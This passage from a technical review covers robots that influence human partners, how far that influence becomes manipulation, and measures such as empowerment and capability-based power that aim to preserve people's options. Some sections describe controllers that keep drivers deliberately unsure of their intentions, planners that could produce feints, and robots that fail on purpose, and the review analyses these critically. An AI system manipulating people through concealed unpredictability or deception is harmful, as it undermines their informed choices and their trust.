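In the table task, the person can also veto the robot's choice, because the table won't move without them. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) extends the method to a task without this veto, in which a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The joystick doesn't move the arm directly, so the robot could go to the bottle it rates higher, but it starts by moving straight ahead, between the two, to see whether the person changes direction. Nikolaidis and colleagues compared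 this robot with one that always ignored the person and one that always followed them. The robot that ignored the person reached its preferred bottle every time, but people trusted it less. The mutually adapting robot did better than the one that always followed, because many people changed their minds, and people trusted the two about equally.

Both the optimal-response car and the adaptability model need a designer to specify how people respond. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) introduced LILI, which learns how a partner responds from repeated encounters. It represents the partner's strategy in each encounter by a few numbers, z, and learns how z changes from one encounter to the next. If cutting in on an aggressive driver tends to make that driver warier next time, the robot can learn to cut in now to benefit from that wariness later.

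In a simulated lunar-lander game, the right landing spot alternated from one encounter to the next. LILI learned the pattern about as quickly as a comparison agent that was given the hidden strategy, while methods that did not learn the pattern landed correctly about half the time. This version of LILI predicted the other agent but did not try to influence it, so the result supports the learning method more than LILI's ability to influence a partner.

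LILI still assumes that the rule by which z changes stays the same. Sagheb and colleagues dropped this assumption by adding a second hidden variable, φ, for the rule itself:

a_H = π_H(s, z)

z′ = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

φ′ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

The person acts on a current strategy z, which changes in the short term according to φ, and φ changes in the long term with experience. For example, z might be "drive defensively" and φ might be "slow down when the car cuts in". After the car has cut in ten times, φ might become "speed up before it can cut in". The robot sees the physical state s and keeps a belief over z and φ, so this is a partially observable decision process in which only z and φ are hidden. Holding φ constant and replacing the belief with a single best guess gives methods like LILI. Setting z to the robot's own plan and removing φ gives the 2016 method.

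In simulations, a robot using the full model influenced partners more often over 100 encounters than one using a method like LILI, which had to start learning again whenever the partners changed their rules. In a driving study, 20 people met each of three kinds of car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The car using the full model slowed people down more than the optimal-response car did, even when random noise was added to the optimal-response car's movements, so noise alone doesn't stop people from working out what a car will do.

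Solving the full model takes a lot of computation, so Sagheb and colleagues also tried a shortcut in which φ is the person's belief about the robot's objective. They gave the robot a bonus for the entropy, or uncertainty, of that belief one step ahead. Eleven people carried blocks across a room to build a tower while a drone flew across their path. With the bonus, the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only at close range, so people could not tell what it would do, as the researchers intended. People let it through more readily, and it spent significantly less time backing up than an optimal-response drone did.

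### BAIT: influence against trust

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, argue that such unpredictability reduces trust, and they built a controller that balances the two. In their task, a robot car starts ahead of a person's car and tries to merge into the person's lane. The person can yield or speed up to block the merge. The two cars meet 20 times in a row, and the person remembers the earlier encounters.

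BAIT tracks a fast variable and a slow one. The fast variable, z, is the person's current strategy, the weight they give to making progress and to avoiding a collision. The slow variable, φ, is the person's belief about the robot. It runs from 0, if they expect the robot to assert itself, to 1, if they expect it to yield. φ affects z because a person who expects the robot to yield tends to press on. The person chooses actions by a version of the softmax rule, using the weights in z.

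The robot can't observe either variable, so it uses a particle filter, which maintains 20 guesses about φ and, for each, 50 guesses about z. The filter gives more weight to guesses about z that fit the person's last few actions. It weights guesses about φ in the same way and also by the geometry of the encounter, such as how tightly the robot has just cut in, but only when the cars are within 25 meters and the robot is ahead.

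To choose its next action, the robot tries out 100 candidate sequences over five time steps. It rules out those that risk a collision or a failed merge and scores the rest by how they would change the person's belief:

Cost = β · C_influence + (1 − β) · C_trust

C_influence = 0.8 · (1 − H(φ))² + 0.2 · φ²

C_trust = 0.9 · H(φ)² + 0.1 · (1 − φ)²

H(φ) is the entropy of the person's belief about whether the robot will yield. It is 0 when the person is certain either way and 1 when they think the odds are even. The setting β runs from 0, for pure trust, to 1, for pure influence. The robot prefers low costs, which come out as follows:

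| Person's belief that the robot will yield | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (certain that it won't) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 1 (certain that it will) | 1.00 | 0 |

The influence-seeking controller works by being hard to predict. It scores best when the person thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the robot will yield. A car that everyone knows will never yield scores almost as badly as one that always does. What BAIT calls trust is also predictability, since the robot never measures whether anyone trusts it.

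Mun and colleagues used a simulation to check whether a car had to be unpredictable to influence the driver. The simulated driver made about as much progress against an assertive but predictable car (1,963 units) as against the trust-seeking car (1,958), but only 1,534 against the influence-seeking car. They conclude that influence depends on the car's predictability rather than the direction of the driver's belief. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when it was very uncertain about the car and aggressive when it had been fairly certain for a while, so a predictable car had little chance of holding it back. Real drivers might well yield to a car that they know will not stop, but the study with people did not include such a car.

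In that study, 30 participants each drove a simulated car with a wheel and pedals through 20 merges with each of three controllers. One controller was always in trust mode, one was always in influence mode, and the third, the adaptive controller, switched between the two modes from one encounter to the next. It switched to influence mode when fewer than 60% of its recent merges had succeeded or when φ rose above 0.7, and back to trust mode once neither condition held. The ratings are medians on a seven-point scale.

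| | Trust | Adaptive | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | Least, and falling over the 20 merges | More than with the trust controller (p < 0.01) | About the same as with the adaptive controller (p = 0.81) |
| "I trusted this AV to behave safely" | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| "I felt comfortable driving alongside this" car | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt "tense or uneasy" | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The adaptive controller got people to yield about as much as the influence controller did, and people trusted it slightly more. Mun and colleagues describe this as preserving trust, but the median trust rating of 3 is below the middle of the scale, and people felt as uneasy as they did with the influence controller. They also found the adaptive controller harder to anticipate than the trust-seeking one, with medians of 4 and 6 respectively.

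The car that people trusted most was both predictable and willing to give way, so the study doesn't show whether they would trust a car that was predictable but firm. Many of them would probably want another driver to behave that way.

### Motion that shows the robot's intention

BAIT's influence mode keeps a person uncertain by using a model of what they believe about the robot. A robot can use the same kind of model to make itself easier to understand. Roboticists call a motion legible if someone watching can tell its goal early on. In 2013, Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished legible motion from predictable motion, which is what a watcher who already knows the goal would expect.

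Suppose the robot is carrying a cube and could set it on the stack or on an empty spot to the left of it. The shortest path to the empty spot is the more predictable one, but it passes close to the stack, so for most of the way the person can't tell where the robot will put the cube. A path that swings wide to the left takes longer but is more legible, because the person can tell almost immediately where the robot is going.

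A planner can score this by how much probability a watcher would give to the true goal g* as the motion unfolds, with more weight on the early moments:

Legibility = Σ w(t) · P(g* | motion up to t) / Σ w(t)

Suppose the watcher assigns the left spot a probability of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 at three moments along the direct path, and 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 along the wide one. If those moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the direct path scores 0.60 and the wide one 0.81.

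This is also influence, because the robot takes a longer path to change what the person thinks and does. A person who knows where the cube is going can clear the spot or reach for something else. But the effect depends on the robot modeling its watcher correctly. Someone who has never seen the robot might mistake a wide swing for a fault, and too much exaggeration could suggest a third goal. A planner could also use the same formula to maximize the probability of the wrong goal, which would produce a feint.

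### Steering a person to a revealing choice

Legible motion tells the person about the robot. The robot can also act so that the person's next move tells it more. Ghose and colleagues call a situation a critical decision point if people with different goals would do different things in it. They measure this by comparing what each pair of goals predicts:

M(s, H) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ(· | s, H), π̄ⱼ(· | s, H))

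The sum runs over all pairs of goals i and j. π̄ᵢ is the prediction for goal i, averaged over that goal's strategies. Here, H is the history of the interaction. D is any symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A situation counts as a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

At the block table, D could be half the sum of the differences between the probabilities. Before anyone has moved, a person who wants a tower and one who wants a bridge both put down a cube, so M is 0. With one cube down, the predictions differ:

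| Next move | Tower | Bridge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On top of the first cube | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Beside it | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Something else | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

M is now 0.7. If the robot places the first cube, it helps with either structure, and the person then makes the move that reveals their goal.

The planner of Ghose and colleagues works similarly. It looks a few moves ahead and weighs how informative the person's next move would be against how useful the robot's own actions are across many goals. In one of their examples, the robot can't tell whether the person is making oatmeal or a parfait, so it fetches a spoon, which both dishes need. This leaves the person fewer steps that fit both dishes, so they soon have to fetch either salt or sugar, each of which fits only one.

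In a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, the planner usually first guessed the right recipe within the first third of the task and made its last wrong guess around the midpoint.

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history | 0.70 |
| Choosing actions for the most information | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
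| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

Ghose and colleagues explain that the robot that only seeks information takes overly specific steps too early, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie. The version that ignores history fetches things that no single recipe uses together. In two trials with a real robot arm, where a researcher played the partner, the full method needed one extra step in one trial and three in the other, while the other methods needed seven to ten.

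The simulated partners made no mistakes, and neither they nor the robot could wait. The ban on waiting matters because a person who can pause doesn't have to reveal anything. The experiments also provide little evidence about people who haven't yet chosen a dish and must decide early if they are left with only salt or sugar.

The same method works against an opponent. In a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots, the seeker lets the hider see it so that the hider evades and ends up near a critical decision point. The seeker then moves out of view, and the hider resumes its route, which reveals where it is going. When a researcher steered the hider, the seeker caught it in 27 time steps on average. A seeker that only chased the hider took 24 steps longer, and one that explored at random took 39 steps longer.

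### When influence becomes manipulation

Sagheb and colleagues use "influence" and "manipulate" almost interchangeably, so a car that slows a driver down counts as manipulating the driver. In ordinary use, "manipulate" is an accusation and implies more than changing someone's behavior. People who write about manipulation disagree on what else it requires. The main proposals are that the manipulator intends the change, that the influence depends on concealment, and that it bypasses the person's own reasoning.

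Intent has a workable equivalent in a planner. The robot intends a change in its partner if it chose its action because of that change and would have chosen differently had it predicted none. By this test, a robot that predicts its partner's actions before planning its own never intends to influence anyone, though it may do so by accident. A robot using any method in this section, including legible motion, does intend to influence its partner. Intent alone therefore can't make influence manipulative.

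To check for concealment, a designer can ask whether the influence would still work if the robot explained what it was doing. To check the third criterion, the designer can ask whether the influence changes the person's behavior through their judgment of the situation or in some other way.

| System | What it intends | Would it survive an explanation? | How it changes behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
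| Legible motion | An early, correct guess about the robot | Yes, and would work better | Gives the person a true cue |
| Decision points in the kitchen | A move that reveals the person's goal | Yes, the person could simply name the dish | Uses up the neutral moves |
| Mutual adaptation | A switch to the robot's plan | Probably, if the robot's plan really is better | Shows another plan and makes refusing slow |
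| BAIT in influence mode | Yielding | Only if it doesn't reveal what it will do this time | Makes pressing on risky |

Legible motion meets only one of these three criteria for manipulation, intent. A planner that produced feints would meet all three, because it would work by making the person reason from a false belief.

Mutual adaptation is harder to judge. When the robot pushes the table its own way, the person can feel it and push back. But the model records only whether the person switched, not whether they saw that the other way was better or just got tired of pushing. The robot also guides people more if it has learned that they tend to go along, so the most accommodating people get their own way least often. If the robot said why it preferred the other direction, people could weigh its reasons. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a related method in which the robot may fail on purpose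 so that the person learns what works. That seems acceptable if the failure shows a real limit of the robot, but deceptive if the robot could have succeeded.

A driver who brakes because BAIT's car might not stop is reasoning correctly about a risk, so BAIT's influence mode doesn't strictly bypass reasoning. But the robot created that risk to make the driver brake, and it withholds the one fact that would let them decide freely. If the car announced that it acts unpredictably, the driver might still brake, much as a goalkeeper gains little from knowing that a striker picks sides at random. This makes the influence look more like pressure than trickery. Sagheb and colleagues' drone comes closer to trickery, because its reward directly favors leaving people unsure of what it is trying to do.

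Mun and colleagues would answer that people otherwise exploit a polite car. That is a reasonable argument on a road, because a car that never gets to merge is of no use to its passengers, and the other driver has no special claim to the lane. It doesn't apply to a partner who wants the same result as the robot. A partner who knows what the robot will do can do at least as well as one who doesn't, provided they use the knowledge sensibly. A robot that gains by keeping its partner guessing must therefore have a different objective from its partner, or a wrong model of what the partner would do with the information. The designer should correct that problem first.

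These criteria cover how the robot changes what a person does, but not whether the person could still have done otherwise, which is a separate question. A driver whom BAIT has kept guessing can still refuse to yield at the next merge, but once a robot has openly laid the long block under a tower, its partner can no longer build the bridge.

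## Measuring what the partner is able to do

Suppose the robot at the block table is 95% sure that the person wants a tower. If it lays the long block flat as a footing, a tower is certain to stand but nobody can build a bridge. If it leaves the block alone, either structure has a 0.9 probability of standing. If the robot earns one point when the person gets what they want, its expected score is 0.95 for using the block and 0.90 for leaving it, so it uses the block.

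The answer changes if the person has a one-in-ten chance of switching to the other structure before the end. The probability that they end up wanting a tower is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so using the block is worth 0.86 points, while leaving it is still worth 0.90. The better move depends on how often people change their minds, which the robot can rarely estimate well. The robot's 95% estimate may also be wrong, and the person may want something that isn't on its list.

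A robot that doesn't know how likely its partner is to adopt each possible goal can still work out what the partner could bring about, which mostly depends on how the blocks, doors or tools in front of them behave. It wouldn't need a separate measure of the partner's ability if it had accurate probabilities for every goal the partner might come to have. People seem to value options even before they have a use for them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

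### Counting reachable states

The measures are easier to compare in a simpler setting than the block table. A person stands in a corridor with four closed doors, each leading to a different room. Each of four buttons opens one door. The person presses one working button and walks through the door it opens, which ends the example.

The simplest measure is a count:

Reach_n(s) = the number of states that the person can get to from state s in n moves

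With all four buttons working, the count is four rooms. If the robot locks two of the doors and disables their buttons, the count falls to two. The measure counts results rather than actions because a fifth button that also opened the kitchen door would give the partner another action but no new result.

The number of moves, n, matters when people can undo things. If the long block is under a tower, the person can't build the bridge in three moves but perhaps could in ten, by first taking the tower apart. A count with no limit on moves would show no loss.

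The count also doesn't measure reliability. Suppose the robot takes over the doors and opens one at random, whichever button the person presses. The person may still end up in any of the four rooms, so the count stays at four, but the buttons no longer do anything. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) make this objection to reachability measures in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, because the actions of others alone can keep a state reachable.

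### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure in 2005 that takes reliability into account. They treated the link between an agent's actions and what it later senses as a communication channel, and asked how much information the agent could send through it:

Emp(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is an action, or a sequence of n actions chosen in advance, and S′ is what the agent senses afterwards. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the result when the action is unknown, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty when it is known. The difference, called mutual information, is the information, in bits, that the result provides about the action. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any probability distribution over actions, p(a), can give.

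If the person presses each of the four working buttons equally often, the room they end up in is uncertain by 2 bits. Knowing the button removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 bits. With two doors locked, it is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues show that in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

The two measures differ when the outcome of an action depends on chance. Suppose faulty wiring makes each button open its own door with a probability of 0.7 and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. Four rooms are still reachable, but empowerment is only 0.64 bits. If the robot opens a door at random, empowerment is zero.

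Taking the maximum keeps the measure from depending on how many actions lead to the same result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) illustrates this with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one result and the last to another. If the agent picked evenly among its actions, it would almost always get the first result, and the mutual information would be just 0.08 bits. But the agent can choose freely between the two results, so the maximum correctly gives 1 bit.

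Empowerment doesn't depend on what the person wants. Suppose all four doors stay shut and the person instead has eight buttons that each turn a lamp a different color. The person then has 3 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 for the four working doors, even though they can't get into any room. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this kind of result. In their example, an animal in a dark place is more empowered if it can produce a flash that it can see, whether or not the flash is useful. But they were looking for a general drive that might guide evolution, and a robot that has to decide which buttons to leave working needs something more selective.

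### Effective empowerment

Finding the best way of choosing actions takes a lot of computation, so many researchers calculate the mutual information for the way the person actually behaves. Yang and colleagues define this quantity, effective empowerment, as follows:

EffEmp(s) = I(A₀, …, A_{H−1}; S_H | S₀ = s)

H is the number of steps, and the probabilities come from the policies that the person, the robot and anyone else present follow. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) estimates a person's influence in this sense and trains an assistant on that estimate.

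Effective empowerment is calculated from a person's actual behavior, so it depends on habit. With four working doors, a person who presses each button equally often has 2 bits of effective empowerment. Someone who goes to the kitchen half the time and to each of two other rooms a quarter of the time has 1.5 bits, and someone who always goes to the kitchen has none. Yang and colleagues explain the idea with two people in locked rooms, one of whom has a key and is more empowered even if they choose not to use it. This is true of empowerment, but by the formula for effective empowerment, a key adds nothing for someone who would never use it.

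This matters less when the same person's behavior appears on both sides of a comparison. Yang and colleagues measure how much an assistant disempowers a bystander by subtracting the bystander's effective empowerment with that assistant from their effective empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. In their example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for colleagues to arrange their own work. The measure can detect this loss even if the assistant has no information about what the colleagues want. But it misses the loss for a colleague who happens never to book a room during the period measured, even though that colleague has also lost the option.

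### Power as the ability to attain goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham brought goals back into the measure in August 2026, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. For each goal on a list of goals a person might have, their robot calculates how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried, without forming a belief about which goal the person actually has.

A goal g is a set of states in which the person has what they want. The person's capability for that goal is:

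- C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is an end state outside g
- C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise

E is the average over possible next states, s′, when the person acts as someone with goal g would and the robot follows its own policy. The discount γ, just below 1, makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach. Suppose the kitchen button works with probability 0.9 and otherwise jams for good. If it works, the person needs one more step to walk in. Their capability for the kitchen is then 1 inside it, γ in front of the open door, and 0.9γ² in the corridor, which is about 0.81 when γ = 0.95.

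The discount also distinguishes a setback from a permanent loss. If the person needs six extra moves to clear away a tower before building the bridge, and γ is 0.9, their capability for the bridge falls to about half of what it was. If the robot had glued the long block down, their capability would fall to zero.

Power adds up the capabilities over all the goals on the list:

Power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ > 1

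Heitzig and Potham derive this form from conditions that they think any such measure should meet.

| Condition on power | What it does to the formula |
|---|---|
| It rises smoothly with each capability and depends only on how attainable the goals are, whichever goals they are. A goal with the same capability in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher, and an unattainable goal adds nothing. | Power depends on a sum over goals of some function of capability |
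| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The function curves upwards |
| Discounting all capabilities by the same factor leaves rankings unchanged | The function is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| The power a person has in two unrelated settings adds up | Power is the logarithm of the sum |

The recursion for a single goal rests on a similar list of conditions. Capability may depend only on the probabilities of what happens. It is zero only when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and one only when they are already there. Otherwise it must rise continuously with their capability at the next step, and anything two prospects have in common must not affect their ranking. These conditions still allow more than one formula, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

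The exponent ζ sets how strongly the measure favors reliable options. If we ignore the discount, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. With an exponent of 1, a person with four goals, each attainable with a probability of one half, also has 1 bit, because the sum is again 2. With an exponent of 2, each of the four goals contributes only a quarter, so the sum is 1 and the person has 0 bits. At that exponent, each of the four goals would need a probability of about 0.71 to give the same power as the two certain ones.

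Heitzig and Potham argue for an exponent of 2 from symmetry. A person who can choose among four rooms has 2 bits, and a person who always ends up in the same room has 0. If chance picks among the four rooms instead, an exponent of 2 gives −2 bits. But this symmetry isn't evidence of what people prefer. Someone who needs medicine from one particular room might well prefer an even chance at all four rooms to certain access to two others.

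Human error also reduces power. If the wiring is perfect but the person presses the wrong button three times in ten, their capability for each room is 0.7 and their power is log₂(4 × 0.49) = 0.97 bits. Power is the same if the person makes no errors but the wiring fails three times in ten. Empowerment, however, is 2 bits for the error-prone person and 0.64 for the faulty wiring, because the maximum is calculated as if the person could use the channel perfectly.

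In the last case, someone has rewired four buttons so that each opens a door other than the one on its label. Each button still leads reliably to a different room, but the person trusts the labels and so never reaches the room they want. The table compares the measures. The effective empowerment values are for a person who presses each available button equally often, and the power values use only the four rooms as goals, no discount and an exponent of 2.

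| | Reachable states | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four working buttons | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two doors locked | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Eight buttons for a lamp | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | −∞ |
| Four rewired buttons | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | −∞ |
| A random door opens | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 bits |

Power is minus infinity when the person can't attain any goal on the list, because the measure then takes the logarithm of zero. Heitzig and Potham normally rule this out by requiring every state to belong to some goal, so that the person has always attained at least one. The example here doesn't meet that requirement, because the corridor belongs to none of the four goals. Heitzig and Potham also drop the requirement when they compare their measure with empowerment.

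### From one person's power to the robot's policy

A robot often affects several people, so Heitzig and Potham combine their power into one figure:

Group(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · Power_h(s))

The sum runs over the people, h, and ξ is a positive number that sets how much the least powerful person counts. The formula treats everyone alike, and adding a person with unlimited power does not change the total. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total.

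Suppose the manager and one colleague each have 1 bit of power over where they meet, and ξ is 1. The total is −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If the assistant raises the manager to 5 bits and leaves the colleague with 0, the total falls to −log₂(1/32 + 1) = −0.04. No increase for the manager could make up for the loss of the colleague's last bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that this protection holds against up to 2^ξ − 1 other people, each starting from 1 bit. With ξ = 1, that is one person, and two others who each rose above 2 bits would outweigh the loss. With ξ = 3, it would take at least eight. Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a kind of minimal individual right.

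The robot also has to consider later moments and uncertain outcomes:

Long(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−η · Group(s_u)))^ρ]

The sum runs over all times u from t onwards. The discount γ_r gives later moments less weight, η penalizes periods in which the group has little power, and ρ penalizes uncertainty. The conditions here allow formulas that are averse to, indifferent to, or in favor of risk and inequality over time. Heitzig and Potham chose aversion to both because they want the robot to avoid taking power away from people.

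The robot then chooses its actions by a version of the softmax rule:

π_r(a | s) ∝ (E[2^(−Long(s′))])^(−β_r)

Suppose a robot looks only one step ahead, with the other parameters at 1, and has to decide whether to lock two of the four doors. Leaving them open gives the person 2 bits and locking them gives 1, so the actions have weights of 4 and 2 when β_r is 1, and the robot leaves the doors open two-thirds of the time. When β_r is 5, it does so 97% of the time.

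The measure is almost certain to miss something about power, and the robot's model of the world will contain errors. A robot that pushed the measure as high as it could would tend to find the cases where the measure is wrong. A moderate β_r limits this, but it also lets the robot make some bad choices where the measure is right, such as locking the doors.

### Goal revelation and a chain of bounds

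*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) connects power with empowerment through a quantity called goal revelation, which is how much an observer would learn about the person's goal from watching what happens. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the goal and the buttons work, seeing the person walk into the kitchen shows that the kitchen is the goal, so goal revelation is 2 bits.

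They proved that four quantities always come in the same order:

B(s) ≤ I(G; path) ≤ I(A → path) ≤ Emp(s)

G is the person's goal, one of N equally likely goals that can't be attained together, and the path is the sequence of states that follows. B is a floor calculated from power:

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^Power / N

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. If e is above (N − 1)/N, which means the person does no better than chance, B is zero.

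The floor on revelation comes from considering an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. This observer is right as often as the person succeeds, and Fano's inequality converts that success rate into a floor in bits. Suppose each button opens its door nine times in ten and otherwise all the doors stay shut. With an exponent of 1, which gives the tightest floor, e is 0.1 and the floor is 1.37 bits. Actual revelation is 1.8 bits, because the observer learns which door the person wanted when one opens and learns nothing when none does.

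The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the path can't contain more information about the goal than it receives from the actions. I(A → path) is directed information, which counts the effect of actions on later states but leaves out the person's reactions to earlier states. It is closely related to effective empowerment. The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over all the ways of choosing actions, and the person's actual behavior is one of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that counts the whole path and lets the person react along the way.

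None of the inequalities works in reverse. Four cases in the corridor, all with four doors that open reliably, show each of them failing:

| | Floor from power | Goal revelation | Information from actual actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person presses the button for the room they want | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The person always presses the same button | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The person presses at random | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
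| The buttons are rewired | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who always presses the same button doesn't use their influence, while someone who presses at random does, but nobody could tell from the result what they wanted. If the buttons were rewired to lead to the wrong rooms, an observer who knew the wiring could still infer the person's goal perfectly from the room they entered. A robot therefore can't check whether it is helping by checking whether it can infer its partner's goal.

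Once a person has chosen a room and goes straight there, their goal fully determines their actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that, for a given goal, such a person generates no directed information. The 2 bits in the table's first row come entirely from uncertainty about which room the person will want. A robot that rewarded directed information when its partner's goal was known would therefore be rewarding hesitation.

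The gap between empowerment and power can be arbitrarily large. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that, for three steps, can either keep four goals within the person's reach or keep a board of seven switches working. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, giving 8³ = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach one of the four at one of the three steps, or reach none, giving 13 paths, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized empowerment would pick the board and leave every goal out of reach. More switches or steps would strengthen that preference.

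Revelation can also be low for two reasons. First, different goals may lead to the same behavior, which defeated the robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's four-block game. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behavior, the interaction can reveal at most 1 bit, however well the person carries out either kind. Second, different behavior may lead to the same results, as when a random door opens regardless of what the person does.

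In simulations of 50,000 random one-step situations with five goals and eight actions, the order held every time. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. Each environment had 50 situations. Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same situation 57.8% of the time, and revelation and the floor 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. But the simulations involved no people and had no lamps or rewired buttons, so they show how well the measures agree when nothing is set up to separate them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also disclose that Claude, a language model, carried out the derivations and drafted the text under one author's direction. The main proof relies on standard inequalities, so others can check it fairly easily.

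Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor on revelation that a designer can estimate from records of a robot in use:

I(G; path) ≥ p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is how often people attained the goal they were pursuing, and q is how often they would have done so by chance. The chance rate q is the average number of goals satisfied per interaction, divided by N. For the buttons that work nine times in ten, p is 0.9 and q is 0.225, so the floor is 1.50 bits. The goals may overlap, but someone has to record what each person was trying to do. Designers also have to check p itself, because the rewired buttons still give a floor of 0.42 bits even though p is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the figure for monitoring but warn against training a robot on it, because that would corrupt the measurement.

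### What the measures leave out

All four measures treat the options they count as equally important, so a room with the person's medicine in it counts as much as a broom cupboard. A designer can narrow what empowerment covers, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the state an agent seeks to control. A sensor that registers only which room the person is in would reduce the lamp's 3 bits to zero. But the designer has then decided that the lamp's colors don't matter, which would be wrong if the person wants to signal to a neighbor with them. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by a belief about what the person wants, but this brings back the inference errors that the measure was meant to avoid.

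The measures don't establish whether the person knows about their options either. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) describe empowerment as quantifying the options "available and visible" to an organism, where "visible" means that the organism can sense the result afterwards. A person facing four unlabeled buttons therefore has 2 bits of empowerment even if they don't know what the buttons do. Capability-based power can reflect this ignorance if the robot's model of the person includes it. The rewired buttons leave the person without power only because the model assumes that they trust the labels. Once they learn the new wiring, they are back to 2 bits, although the doors haven't changed. The robot could therefore overestimate a person's power by assuming that they know what it knows. Someone who can open every door may also not feel in control, and testing that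 requires experiments with people.

Somebody also has to choose what counts as a separate state or goal. Suppose a designer who cares about cooking lists eight goals in the kitchen, such as standing at the sink or at the stove, and one for each of the other three rooms. The person now has log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits. Locking two of the other rooms takes away 0.29 bits instead of a full bit, while locking the kitchen takes away 1.87. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and consider making every possible state a goal. Nobody would then have to choose the goals, but the lamp's eight colors would count as eight goals, and a person shut in the corridor with the lamp would score higher than one with four working doors.

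They also suggest drawing the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the robot needs no data on the individual. This protects the person's privacy and avoids some errors about what they want, but it works worst for people with unusual goals. A robot that infers goals can detect from a series of improbable moves that one is missing from its list, but a robot that measures the person's power has no such evidence. It can put an unlisted goal out of the person's reach without any drop in the power it measures.

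## Choosing help that keeps the partner's options open

A robot can use any of these measures as an objective. Suppose heavy boxes block a hallway and a person needs to get past. A robot that infers goals works out which door the person is heading for and clears a path to it. A robot that protects options observes where the person and the boxes are, estimates how many outcomes the person could bring about from there, and makes the move that most increases that number. This second robot can't mistake the person's goal, because it doesn't infer one. It can still hinder the person, since people often have to give up some options to get what they want.

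### Assistance via empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this idea into a reward for a robot that learns by trial and error:

R = R_original + c · Emp(person)

R_original covers whatever matters regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts.

The first test used a grid where a simulated person headed straight for a goal square. Heavy blocks that only the robot could move trapped the person in a corner or in the center. To estimate empowerment, the robot sampled 1,000 possible futures and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. The comparison robots inferred the goal from the person's steps. The table gives success rates over 100 random goals, with the average number of steps in successful trials in parentheses.

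| Robot | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

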